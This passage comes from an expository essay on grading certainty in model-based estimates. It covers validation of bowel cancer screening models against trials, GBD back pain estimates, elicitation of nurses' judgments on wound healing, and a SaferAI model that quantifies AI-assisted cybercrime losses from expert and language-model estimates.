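MISCAN-Colon also predicted too many cancers found at the examination and too many over the ten years, especially in the control group. All three models made the same error of predicting too many adenomas in the upper bowel among people sent for a colonoscopy, an examination of the whole bowel.

Earlier checks had not revealed the problem. MISCAN-Colon's predictions of US cases and deaths from 1975 to 2000 were within 6% of the recorded figures. National totals show when cancers appear but not when the adenomas they grew from began, so models with very different dwell times can match them. When the team compared the model with a Californian sigmoidoscopy programme, many combinations of test sensitivity and adenoma duration fitted the results. The UK trial could distinguish between these combinations because it followed screened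 and unscreened people for a decade.

The MISCAN team lengthened the dwell time and recalibrated the model. Its predictions for both cancers and deaths then fell within the trial's margins of error. The CRC-SPIN team also used the trial. *Sequentially calibrating a Bayesian microsimulation model to incorporate new information and assumptions* describes adding the trial's rate of cancers found at screening, 0.32% among 40,674 people, to the calibration. The earlier figure came from a study of 1,994 people.

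### Later trials

Modellers cannot test a model against a trial they have already fitted it to. Buskermolen and colleagues therefore checked the new MISCAN-Colon against NORCCAP, a Norwegian trial of one sigmoidoscopy with 78,220 people in the control group and 20,572 invited to screening. Later, van den Berg, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues used all three models to simulate NordICC, the first randomised trial of colonoscopy screening in people at average risk (*NordICC Trial Results in Line With Expected Colorectal Cancer Mortality Reduction*, 2023). Only 42% of the people invited to screening in NordICC had a colonoscopy.

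| Trial and follow-up | Outcome | Predicted reduction | Observed reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORCCAP, 10 to 12 years | New cancers | 15% | 20% (8 to 30) |
| NORCCAP, 10 to 12 years | Deaths | 32% | 27% (6 to 44) |
| NordICC, 10 years, as invited | New cancers | 11% to 28% | 18% (7 to 30) |
| NordICC, 10 years, as invited | Deaths | 24% to 32% | 10% (-16 to 36) |
| NordICC, 10 years, if all attended | New cancers | 26% to 61% | 31% (17 to 45) |
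| NordICC, 10 years, if all attended | Deaths | 53% to 70% | 50% (23 to 73) |

Some of the model's agreement with the NORCCAP trial doesn't count as validation, because Buskermolen and colleagues lowered the model's rate of new adenomas by 11% to match the trial's control group, which had fewer cancers than Norway as a whole. The close match in that group, 141.8 predicted cases against 141.0 observed per 100,000 person-years, was therefore almost guaranteed. The predicted effect of screening was a real test. The model predicted that screening would find 2,105 adenomas, just outside the trial's interval around the observed 2,210. Buskermolen and colleagues also published forecasts for 15 to 17 years of follow-up, with hazard ratios of 0.84 for new cancers and 0.72 for deaths, so that later results could test them. They had found no earlier example of anyone testing such a model's forecasts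 in this way.

Van den Berg and colleagues concluded that the models were consistent with NordICC, because the predictions for invited people fell inside the trial's confidence intervals. This is a weak test for deaths, because the interval runs from a 36% reduction to a 16% increase, so a model in which colonoscopy had no effect on deaths would also have passed. In the simulations where everyone attended, at least one model predicted a 61% reduction in new cancers, well above the trial's upper limit of 45%.

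*Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality* (Kaminski, Kalager and Loberg, 2026) reports the trial's 13-year results. The American Gastroenterological Association's summary, *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years*, gives a 19% reduction in new cancers among those invited to screening. This is at the low end of the 18% to 33% reduction the models had forecast at 15 years.

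The models' predictions for deaths fit the trial less well. The trial found a 12% reduction, with a risk ratio of 0.88 and an interval from 0.68 to 1.08 (HMP Global, 2026). The models' ten-year range of 24% to 32% lies at the edge of that interval. The models predicted that an invitation would prevent 10 to 12 deaths per 10,000 people within ten years, whereas the trial found about 6 prevented within 13 years. For people who have a colonoscopy, the trial's estimate is about 30% fewer deaths, which its investigators call imprecise, compared with the models' 53% to 70% at ten years.

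All three models' estimates are above the observed figures, which could reflect an error in an assumption they share. Van den Berg and colleagues suggest they may have been wrong to assume that people who accept screening have the same cancer risk as those who decline, or that colonoscopy in the trial was highly sensitive. The trial's investigators suggest another explanation. Their control group had about as many new cancers as they had expected when planning the trial but only about half as many deaths, which they think may be due to better treatment. If more patients now survive bowel cancer, screening can prevent fewer deaths, and a model with outdated survival figures will overstate its benefit.

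The trial may also be too short. *Effects of Screening Colonoscopy on Colorectal Cancer Mortality* argues that the ten-year result probably understated the benefit for that reason. A comment in *The Lancet*, which the French cancer institute reproduces (Institut national du cancer, 2026), instead treats the 13-year results as a reason to revise modelled and observational estimates of a reduction of 50% or more. The trial has recorded 342 bowel cancer deaths so far, too few to settle the question.

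### What validation adds to input ratings

Before the UK trial, a rater assessing dwell time as an input would have found little direct evidence for any value. The 10.6 years in MISCAN-Colon and the roughly 25 years in the other two models would have received the same poor rating, and the lowest-input rule would have given all three models the same limit. Applying the rule could have identified dwell time as a weak point, but it took the trial to show which model had it wrong and by how much.

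External validation also tests assumptions that no rater would list as inputs. For example, the models placed too many adenomas in the upper bowel, which became visible only when Rutter and colleagues compared the output with real patients. Comparing a model with a trial tests its inputs, structure and code together, instead of assessing each body of evidence separately as a rating of inputs does.

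A trial can then improve a model's inputs. After recalibration, the dwell time in MISCAN-Colon rested partly on a large randomised trial, which is a reason to rate that input higher and so raise the limit on the certainty of the output. A rater who does this should not count the same trial again as validation, which is why the check against NORCCAP, a separate trial, mattered.

Validation supports a model only for the outcomes, people and period that were compared. *Effectiveness of Colonoscopy Screening vs Sigmoidoscopy Screening in Colorectal Cancer* reports a simulation whose results for new cancers matched those in the Norwegian part of NordICC. The simulation also predicted a 32% reduction in deaths over 15 years, but the researchers could not check that estimate because NordICC had not published death figures for Norway. A rater could reasonably rate the model's estimate for new cancers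 higher than its estimate for deaths. The US advice to have a colonoscopy every ten years is even further from the evidence, because these trials tested a single examination.

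## Inputs nobody has measured: borrowed data and expert estimates

The UK sigmoidoscopy trial gave bowel cancer modellers evidence on dwell time that they had lacked for years. Many inputs are never measured in such a trial. When nobody has measured an input, modellers either borrow a value from another place, period or treatment, or ask experts to estimate it. GRADE already covers borrowed values under indirectness, but expert estimates have been harder to fit into the framework.

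### Back pain in countries without surveys

The Global Burden of Disease Study (GBD) estimates how common illnesses are and how much disability they cause. Its 2019 edition covers 204 countries and territories from 1990 to 2019, and its figures can influence which conditions receive money. No country surveys every illness every year, so a model fills the gaps with data from neighbouring countries and with covariates, which are national characteristics associated with an illness. In the simplest version, a country without a survey of knee arthritis is assigned its region's average, adjusted for differences such as an older population. If a country has its own survey, its estimate falls between the survey result and the regional average, and is closer to the survey result when the survey is larger.

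*Certainty of the Global Burden of Disease 2019 Modelled Prevalence Estimates* traced the studies behind the figures for three painful conditions in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Spain and Switzerland.

| Condition | Countries with any study of their own | Studies | Estimates rated low | Estimates rated very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low back pain | 5 of 5 | 67 | 4 | 1 |
| Neck pain | 2 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
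| Knee osteoarthritis | 2 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Six of the 15 national estimates were not based on a national study. The share is probably higher in other countries, because four of the five countries are rich and the reviewers checked beforehand that at least some data existed.

The surveys that do exist are hard to combine. Australian estimates of the 12-month prevalence of back pain ranged from 2.9% to 54.8%. An Austrian school survey was filed under Australia. Two articles that both report 39.8% appear to describe the same 1,470 schoolchildren. Each is counted once for Spain and once for Switzerland, so this one sample would make up four of the 67 back pain studies.

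For neck pain, Spain's only study was a survey of women in the Madrid region, in which 38% of those approached took part and 6.0% reported neck pain in the past year. Brazil's only study covered 600 people and found neck pain in 20.3%. The model's estimates over the three decades are 2.6% to 3.9% for Spain and 1.9% to 3.0% for Brazil. The two surveys defined neck pain differently, and a model has to convert their results to a common definition, so its figures need not match theirs. But the conversion reversed the order of the two countries, which suggests the result depends at least as much on the adjustments and the borrowed data as on the surveys.

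The reviewers started every estimate at high certainty and deducted two levels for risk of bias, one for doubts about the model's structure and one for weak and incomplete inputs. They deducted a further level for indirectness from the six estimates without a national study. They also deducted a level for inconsistency from two estimates that changed for no apparent reason. Modelled back pain in Switzerland fell from 19.1% to 15.0% between 2016 and 2019, although no Swiss study covers those years.

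The deduction for inconsistency can leave an estimate with more data rated lower than one with less. Swiss back pain, with 19 studies, ended up at very low certainty, while Canadian back pain, with seven, stayed at low because its curve was smooth. A model can easily produce smooth curves and narrow uncertainty intervals when it has no data to follow. The reviewers deducted nothing for imprecision because the intervals were narrow, yet they noticed that the width did not depend on how many studies a country had. Nobody had surveyed neck pain in Switzerland, but the model's estimates stay between 4.6% and 4.9% across 30 years, with uncertainty limits between 3.7% and 6.2%. A narrow interval around a borrowed figure mostly reflects how similar the model assumes countries to be. A stricter rater could have deducted a level for imprecision from all 15 estimates, which would have left every one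 at very low.

The reviewers could not find out which inputs the estimates were sensitive to, so they could not use the lowest-input rule as written. They also could not examine the insurance claims and other sources the model uses in addition to the surveys.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Muñoz Laguna (2024), in *Global Burden of Disease Estimates of Low Back Pain*, notes that researchers often repeat GBD's claim that back pain is the leading cause of disability worldwide and overlook the limitations of the estimates behind it. A health ministry that only wants to know whether back pain is a large problem can tolerate a big error, but a Swiss ministry could not find out from the model whether back pain had declined since 2016, because the model produced the decline.

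### Asking nurses about wounds

Pressure ulcers, or bedsores, affect between 5% and 32% of hospital patients at any one time, according to *A pilot randomised controlled trial of negative pressure wound therapy*. Negative pressure wound therapy applies suction through a dressing. British hospitals used it widely for severe ulcers without robust evidence that it worked. In *Methods to assess cost-effectiveness and value of further research*, Soares, Dumville and colleagues (2013) built a model to decide whether the National Health Service should pay for the therapy and whether a large trial would be worth its cost.

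In the model, patients move between states such as an open ulcer and a healed one, at rates that depend on the treatment. Some trials had measured healing, but they were small. The modellers found no usable evidence on complications, closure surgery or recurrence in British patients, or on how severe ulcers affect the risk of death. So they asked nurses for estimates, as *Methods to elicit experts' beliefs over uncertain quantities* (2011) describes.

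Twenty-three nurses came to a face-to-face session and received training in expressing uncertainty. Each then answered more than 30 questions alone at a computer. Eighteen concerned uncertain quantities, and for each of these the nurse placed 21 crosses on a grid of percentages. Nurses stacked the crosses in a few columns if they were sure and spread them out if they were not. Soares (2017), in *Making best use of evidence for explicit decisions in health care*, explains that the team asked only for proportions of patients, because nurses can observe those but not the rates a model uses.

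The modellers then converted the answers into monthly chances of healing. If a nurse thinks 40% of ulcers heal within six months on a standard dressing, and the chance is the same every month, the monthly chance is about 8%. To compare treatments, each nurse assumed her best guess for the standard dressing, a hydrocolloid, was true, and then estimated healing with another dressing. If her figures were 40% for hydrocolloid and 25% for foam, ulcers would heal with foam at about 0.56 times the hydrocolloid rate.

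The nurses disagreed even about the patients they saw. Slides on *Methods to elicit experts’ beliefs over uncertain quantities in health technology assessment*, a study by Soares, Bojke and colleagues, show nurses' estimates of the share of patients who have a grade 3 ulcer rather than the deeper grade 4. One nurse's best guess was 70%, with a range of 65% to 75%. Another's was 60%, with a range of 30% to 85%. A third guessed 45% and was very unsure. Some of this variation is real, since nurses work in different places with different patients.

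The disagreement about treatments was larger. The table converts the logarithms in the slides into healing-rate ratios. A ratio above 1 means faster healing than with hydrocolloid.

| Treatment | Existing evidence | Nurses' estimates | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam | 1.03 (0.14 to 6.4) | 0.38 (0.002 to 81) | 0.40 (0.12 to 1.23) |
| Alginate | 0.83 (0.17 to 3.1) | 1.00 (0.53 to 1.9) | 0.76 (0.12 to 4.8) |
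| Negative pressure therapy | 1.20 (0.11 to 13.9) | 1.57 (0.52 to 4.8) | 1.60 (0.31 to 8.2) |

The "existing evidence" for foam was borrowed: no patient had healed in either arm of its only trial, so the modellers had assumed that foam resembled the other dressings. This assumption gave foam a fair chance of being the most cost-effective option. The nurses consistently expected foam to do worse, though they were very uncertain. Once the modellers added the nurses' answers, foam's chance of being cost-effective fell substantially, and the analysis no longer supported further research on it. The most efficient design for a new trial had three arms and about 400 patients, and did not include foam.

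In the foam row, the nurses' interval is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. Weighting the two sources by their precision would give a combined ratio of about 0.92, but the slides give 0.40, with an interval far narrower than that of either source. The numbers fit if the modellers dropped the borrowed estimate and used the uncertainty of the nurses' average in place of the spread between nurses. Dividing that spread by the square root of 23 gives an interval from 0.13 to 1.17, very close to the published one. Statisticians do the same when they average 23 independent measurements, but nurses who trained in the same system and read the same guidelines can share a mistaken view of foam, just as the screening models could share a wrong input.

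### Evidence from experts and opinions of experts

GRADE's view of such answers comes from Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*. A Canadian task force listed expert opinion as the lowest level of evidence in 1979, and some rankings still place it there. Schünemann and colleagues argue that opinion is not evidence at any level. A surgeon who reports that none of 100 patients died of prostate cancer after an operation supplies evidence. If the same surgeon says the operation is effective, that is a conclusion, and others need to see what it is based on.

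Schünemann and colleagues would let panels use what experts have observed, but only when research is missing or inadequate. A panel would first identify the questions that research cannot answer, then collect experts' observations on a structured form, appraise them as it would a study, and circulate the result before it meets. In one guideline on a rare and often fatal clotting disorder, the panel asked specialists how many patients they had seen and how large each treatment's effects were. It treated the answers as a case series, which describes patients without a comparison group, and rated their certainty very low because of risk of bias and imprecision. Schünemann and colleagues expect this procedure to reduce the weight that panels give to experts.

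The distinction is harder to apply than the surgeon's example suggests. The specialists in that guideline had to estimate the size of an effect, which involves judging what would have happened without treatment. A nurse's grid of crosses mixes the two even more, because it does not separate the patients she remembers from what she was taught.

Other methodologists reject the distinction. *Defining expert opinion in clinical guidelines*, which examined 98 guideline manuals, treats what experts have observed as one form of expert opinion, alongside inconclusive and low-quality research. Of 66 infectious disease guidelines in *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines*, 32 allowed expert opinion, and half of those used a scale that puts it on the same level as low or very low quality evidence. Readers cannot tell from such a rating whether a recommendation rests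 on a few small studies or only on the opinions of experts.

### The York protocol

Schünemann and colleagues say little about how to get estimates from experts. Modellers have developed methods for this, known as structured expert elicitation, but have not agreed on them. Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018), in *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, found 21 economic models that had used it, with between 2 and 23 experts each. Fourteen of the teams questioned experts separately and combined the answers mathematically, and three sought a consensus. The teams' choices often had little research behind them.

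The York group had compared the two approaches in a pilot for the wound study. In *Comparison of Mathematical and Behavioural Elicitation Approaches*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2008) had seven experts answer six questions, four of which had known answers, first alone and then as a group. According to Soares, the experts came closer to the known values as a group, but they also agreed on something impossible, that 70% of patients would have healed before 50% had. Consensus also tends to make ranges too narrow, since people who have agreed on one answer no longer report their doubts. For the main study, the team therefore questioned the nurses separately and asked them not to confer.

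With funding that followed from this work, the group wrote *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and Claxton, 2021). It recommends choosing experts for their knowledge of the subject, even if they have no training in probability. The experts should answer separately, at least at first, and the questions should be about things they could observe. The last recommendation is close to Schünemann's distinction, because experts can estimate how many ulcers heal in six months from the patients they have seen, while estimating a hazard ratio requires them to draw a conclusion.

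Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) report in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* that, for almost every choice in designing an elicitation, they found no empirical evidence to support a recommendation. Their protocol therefore lists the choices modellers face and gives reasons for a default. Following it lets a rater inspect how the elicitation was done, which helps in judging risk of bias, but it cannot show that the experts' answers are right.

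### Scoring experts on known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a method for checking experts' estimates, called the Classical Model. Experts answer the questions of interest together with calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert usually gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding.

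Each expert gets two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how well the true answers fit the expert's stated ranges. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.

Suppose two experts answer ten calibration questions. For the first, eight true values fall inside her ranges, split evenly around her middle values, while one falls above its range and one below. Her accuracy score is about 0.83. For the second, only four fall inside, with three above and three below, and his score is about 0.002. Even if his informativeness score were twice hers, his weight would be less than a two-hundredth of hers. Cooke designed the method to penalize overconfidence this heavily, and overconfidence is common.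 Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

With so few questions, though, luck matters a lot. If the better expert had missed two more, one on each side, her score would have fallen from 0.83 to about 0.10. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. In the York pilot, the weights changed with the choice of calibration questions, and the team could not say which questions were relevant. It gave all 23 nurses equal weight.

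Whether the weights improve accuracy depends on the test. Cooke's weighting scored better than equal weighting in 44 of 45 early studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these scores used the method's own formula and the same questions that had set the weights, which resembles checking a model against the data used to calibrate it. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Cooke's weighting scored better in 32 of 33 later studies when tested on the same questions. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, it still scored better in 26 of 33, but mainly because its ranges were narrower. On accuracy alone, equal weighting did slightly better.

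Part of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges at all. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used answers from 530 experts to 580 calibration questions. Taking the middle of the experts' combined ranges, with equal weights, improved on averaging their best guesses by 46%. Weighting experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' single-number forecasts include so many extreme errors that averaging more of them may not bring the result closer to any stable value. This is another reason to distrust a narrow interval obtained by dividing by the square root of the number of experts.

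### What rating an elicited input can receive

The argument for rating expert estimates as very low certainty is that, at best, they summarise patients recalled from memory, whom nobody selected systematically or compared with a control group. Such evidence starts at low in GRADE, and risk of bias and imprecision lower it further, as they did for the clotting disorder. Estimates of treatment effects are especially vulnerable to bias. For example, nurses may use foam on worse wounds and would then see it fail more often, however well it works. Asking more nurses would not remove this bias.

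Elicited frequencies are more credible because experts do not have to imagine a comparison. A nurse who has treated hundreds of ulcers has seen roughly how many are grade 3. If she and her colleagues have also scored well on calibration questions about similar frequencies, a rater has something close to external validation of the experts, though not of their answer. Structured methods also address some of the specific reasons for rating down, since a fixed list of questions limits selective recall and separate answers keep one confident expert from dominating. Schünemann and colleagues do not discuss scored elicitation, so this argument extends their position without contradicting it.

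Rough estimates can also be enough when the rating is only about whether a value is above a threshold. Suppose a hospital will fund follow-up visits if at least 10% of healed ulcers come back, and every nurse's range lies above 20%. The hospital then only needs to know that the nurses aren't all overestimating by more than a factor of two.

These arguments support low certainty for a frequency that experts have observed, if they scored well on closely related questions. Moderate certainty would be hard to defend unless the study asked many more calibration questions than most do. Very low is still the right rating for an effect when experts have never seen a fair comparison, however carefully the researchers questioned them. Good scores on other questions are little evidence of whether foam was used on worse wounds.

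Under the lowest-input rule, any result that depends on the comparison with foam therefore also has very low certainty. This does little to weaken the proposal for a trial of negative pressure therapy, because the reason for a trial is that so little is known. Leaving foam out of that trial is harder to justify. That choice depends on the model's least certain input, and a trial without a foam arm could not test the nurses' estimates.

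## A model of AI-assisted cybercrime built on elicited estimates

The wound modellers asked nurses about the quantities that trials had not measured well, but a model published in December 2025 by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, relies on judgment for almost everything. It estimates how much more damage attackers could do to computer systems with the help of AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and also intend it for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems.

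The scenarios range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to a state agency that steals weapons designs. Two involve ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The modellers had many more to choose from, since the methodology paper's example gives 560 combinations of types of attacker, target and attack. They favoured scenarios that had been common in the past and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a real difference.

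### From benchmark scores to dollars

In every scenario the model multiplies four factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × cost of a successful attack

The chance of success is itself a product of the success rates of an attack's steps, because the modellers assume that an attack fails if any step fails. In the scenario where ransomware gangs target small firms, nine steps have a success rate below 100%, and those rates multiply to 6.4%. Errors in the rates compound, so if all nine were a tenth too high, the product would be more than twice the true figure.

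The modellers first estimate the factors for a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help. They then estimate them again for attackers who have AI of a given ability, measured by two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. Estimators look at one task and suppose that an AI can reliably solve it and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They then judge what value a factor would have if attackers had that AI. Repeating this for several tasks gives a scale that converts benchmark scores into attacker numbers, success rates and costs.

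A Bayesian network combines these estimates. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows, and the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that point to it. Here the arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors and from the factors to the total loss, so changing a score changes the factors that depend on it and the total loss. The arrows cannot form a loop, which makes it hard to represent defenders and attackers responding to each other.

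To calculate a total, a computer picks one estimator at random, draws a value for each factor from that estimator's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times. Drawing all the values in each run from one estimator keeps that person's judgments together and leaves disagreement between estimators in the final spread. Dividing the spread by the square root of the number of experts, as the wound modellers seem to have done, would have removed most of that disagreement.

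### A baseline of borrowed figures

The published example is the baseline for ransomware against small firms. It assumes 10 gangs of about ten people each, 200 attempts per gang each year, a 6.4% success rate and a cost of $0.8 million per success, for a total cost of $102 million a year.

The figure of 10 gangs comes from a series of assumptions. The modellers start with 700 partners of ransomware operators, based partly on the size of one well-known operation. They assume that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size and skill, that 40% of those gangs target firms of the right size, that 40% of those use a particular form of extortion, and that 29% of those get in by a particular route. Reports of the share using that form of extortion ranged from about 30% to 96%. At 96%, the baseline loss would be 2.4 times as high.

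Evidence on attempts is even harder to use, because sources count different things. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 500 a day for every person the modellers think is involved. They rejected that figure and settled on 200 a year, which lies between a guess at what a gang could manage (150) and a figure calculated from successful attacks (350). The cost estimates come from industry surveys and are unstable. In one survey, the average cost of recovering from an attack fell by almost half in a year.

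Murray and colleagues compared the result with outside data. Their figures imply that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. Scaled up to all 3,000 people they think are involved, that gives about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims reportedly paid worldwide in 2024. This comparison tests the estimates of attempts, success rates and ransoms together. But it covers only ransoms, which make up about a fifth of the cost of an attack, and it cannot reveal an error in the number of gangs. If there were 20 gangs instead of 10, their combined income would double, but so would the number of people the modellers divide by, leaving the worldwide total unchanged.

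One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, the modellers secretly changed three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three altered probabilities.

### Nine experts and a language model with five personas

The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked only on the small-firm ransomware scenario, and each made 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For every estimate they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Between rounds they discussed their reasons in a workshop led by experienced forecasters.

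Much of the experts' disagreement was about what holds attackers back. Some thought AI would bring in new gangs by supplying technical skill. Others thought the main barriers were money, contacts and a reputation that makes threats believable, none of which AI provides. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at coding would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

The experts' ranges did not always reflect how sure they should have been. Experts whose answers were further from the group's average would be expected to give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline although AI was supposed to help, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts did simple calibration exercises, but the modellers did not weight them by performance, whereas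 Cooke's method does.

For the other eight scenarios, the modellers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to give estimates as five specialists, such as a malware analyst. They used one round of estimates, because a second round changed them little, and asked a human expert to look for implausible answers.

They also ran the language model on the small-firm scenario to compare it with the nine experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack, its estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the language model's figures for gangs, attempts and cost were each half the experts', its total would be one-eighth of theirs. The experts' increases in total harm were much larger than the language model's, in some cases by more than a factor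 of ten.

The comparison is inexact because the experts had judged fewer tasks. On Cybench, their figure for the AI of late 2025 assumes that it could solve the 11 easiest tasks, while the language model's figure assumes the 19 easiest. The experts therefore predicted much more harm from an AI that was weaker on that benchmark.

The language model also gave narrower ranges, and its five personas' estimates differed less from one another. Murray and colleagues suggest that the personas may be too similar. They share the same training data, so their agreement is even weaker evidence than agreement between cancer models that use the same registries. The language model sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the question assumed that this AI could also solve the easier ones.

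Earlier tests of the language model's estimates had mixed results. Murray and colleagues report in the methodology paper that the estimates reflected how difficult tasks were and changed sensibly when the researchers varied the attacker's skill or the strength of the defence. However, the estimates closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts. These tests show that the estimates are consistent, but nobody has compared them with real changes in crime.

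### How much harm the model predicts

With the best AI of late 2025, estimated harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further when AI was assumed to be able to solve the hardest of the tasks used from both benchmarks. Since the modellers had excluded scenarios in which they expected little effect, a rise in most of the remaining ones was likely from the start.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce harm. This was partly because the language model estimated that current tools would slow skilled attackers down, and partly because it often narrowed the range of possible values. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the cybercrime model calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. With a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40, the average is 13.5. If the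 most likely value stays at 10 but the range narrows to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10. The estimated harm could therefore fall even if the language model's best guess had not changed.

The table gives the language model's most likely values for ransomware against small firms. The totals in the fifth row come from multiplying these values as in the baseline, and the last two rows come from the 100,000 simulated draws.

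| | No AI help | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Cost per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Product of the rows above | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |
| Most likely simulated total | – | $103 million | $196 million |
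| 90% range of simulated totals | – | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

Multiplying the model's factors gives annual losses about 2.5 times as high with the AI of late 2025, and 5.7 times as high with AI that solves the hardest tasks. Better odds of success contribute more to the rise than any other factor. The simulated totals are usually lower, because most draws include at least one low value, but a few draws are extremely high. The top of the range for late 2025 is about 200 times the bottom.

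Murray and colleagues compare averages, which depend heavily on a few high draws. In the version that uses human experts' estimates, the average is higher than three-quarters of the simulated totals. This happens easily when the model samples all experts equally. If eight experts expect losses of $100 million and one expects $5 billion, the average is $644 million, an amount none of them expects.

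### Rating the estimate

The rating below is an original application of the 2021 guidance, not one published by the GRADE working group or the model's developers. The output is the annual loss from ransomware attacks on small firms when gangs have the best AI of late 2025. The threshold is $1 billion a year, the figure Murray and colleagues use to illustrate the kind of claim their method could support. Both totals for late-2025 AI are below $1 billion, so the rating applies to the claim that losses stay below that threshold.

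| Input | Source | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Which benchmark tasks the AI can solve | Observed, with a rough conversion | Moderate |
| Cost of an attack | Industry surveys, with adjustments | Low |
| Gangs, attempts and success rates without AI | Scattered reports and assumptions | Very low |
| Change in each factor because of AI | Judgment of experts and a language model | Very low |

The conversion of benchmark scores is rough because AI systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. On BountyBench, the best system with published results had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. The modellers added up these ranks and found that the ranks of the 14 easiest tasks had about the same total. They therefore treated the system as able to solve those 14 tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

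The last row of the table matters most. Nobody has observed the same gangs with and without AI, and the nine experts were judging a hypothetical AI defined by the hardest puzzle it could solve. Their estimates therefore have very low certainty, for the same reason as the nurses' comparison of foam with other dressings. Replacing the experts with a language model does not improve the estimates.

The model multiplies its factors, so its output is sensitive to every one of them. Consistent with this, no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty in the developers' global sensitivity analysis. The lowest-input rule therefore limits the output to very low certainty. The other domains cannot lower the rating further, but assessing them shows which problems would remain if the inputs improved.

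**Credibility.** The model's structure is explicit and simple enough for anyone to criticise, unlike that of many health models. The model leaves out defenders' responses and does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although more people would presumably attack if success became more likely. Nobody has compared the predicted effect of AI with observed losses.

**Directness.** Solving benchmark puzzles is very different from robbing a firm. The modellers linked ransom payments to Cybench while acknowledging that payments may have little to do with either benchmark. The largest increase for late-2025 AI was in the scenario about fraudulent emails, yet neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The middle column of the results table also no longer describes current AI. A leading model solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, another solved 55% of the tasks it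 attempted by autumn 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable. The right-hand column is probably closer, but it is the top of the scale, so an AI that barely solves the hardest tasks gets the same estimate as one that could do much more. This is why the developers' own rules exclude benchmarks that the best systems have mastered.

**Inconsistency and imprecision.** The human experts and the language model can differ by a factor of ten on the increase in harm. Ten times the $258 million in the table would be $2.6 billion, which is above the $1 billion threshold. The range simulated from the language model's estimates alone also includes the threshold. Either problem would justify lowering the rating if the inputs had been better.

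A less demanding claim, such as that AI increases losses from cybercrime by any amount, can earn a higher rating. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from outside the model, describing two investigations by Anthropic. In one, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign linked to the Chinese state. These cases have no comparison group, but they are observations, and most of the estimates also indicate an increase. Low certainty would be a reasonable rating for this claim.

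### Other ways of grading confidence in AI risk estimates

Some AI researchers have tried to measure confidence through safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The researchers assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities into one figure for the conclusion. As Murray and colleagues note, a high figure requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the conclusion is about 60% likely to hold. This method is stricter than the lowest-input rule, but it needs a believable probability for each claim, which GRADE does not require.

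A framework by Wisakanto and colleagues uses broad bands instead of exact probabilities and asks assessors to document their assumptions. The resulting level describes the size of a risk, not the certainty of the estimate.

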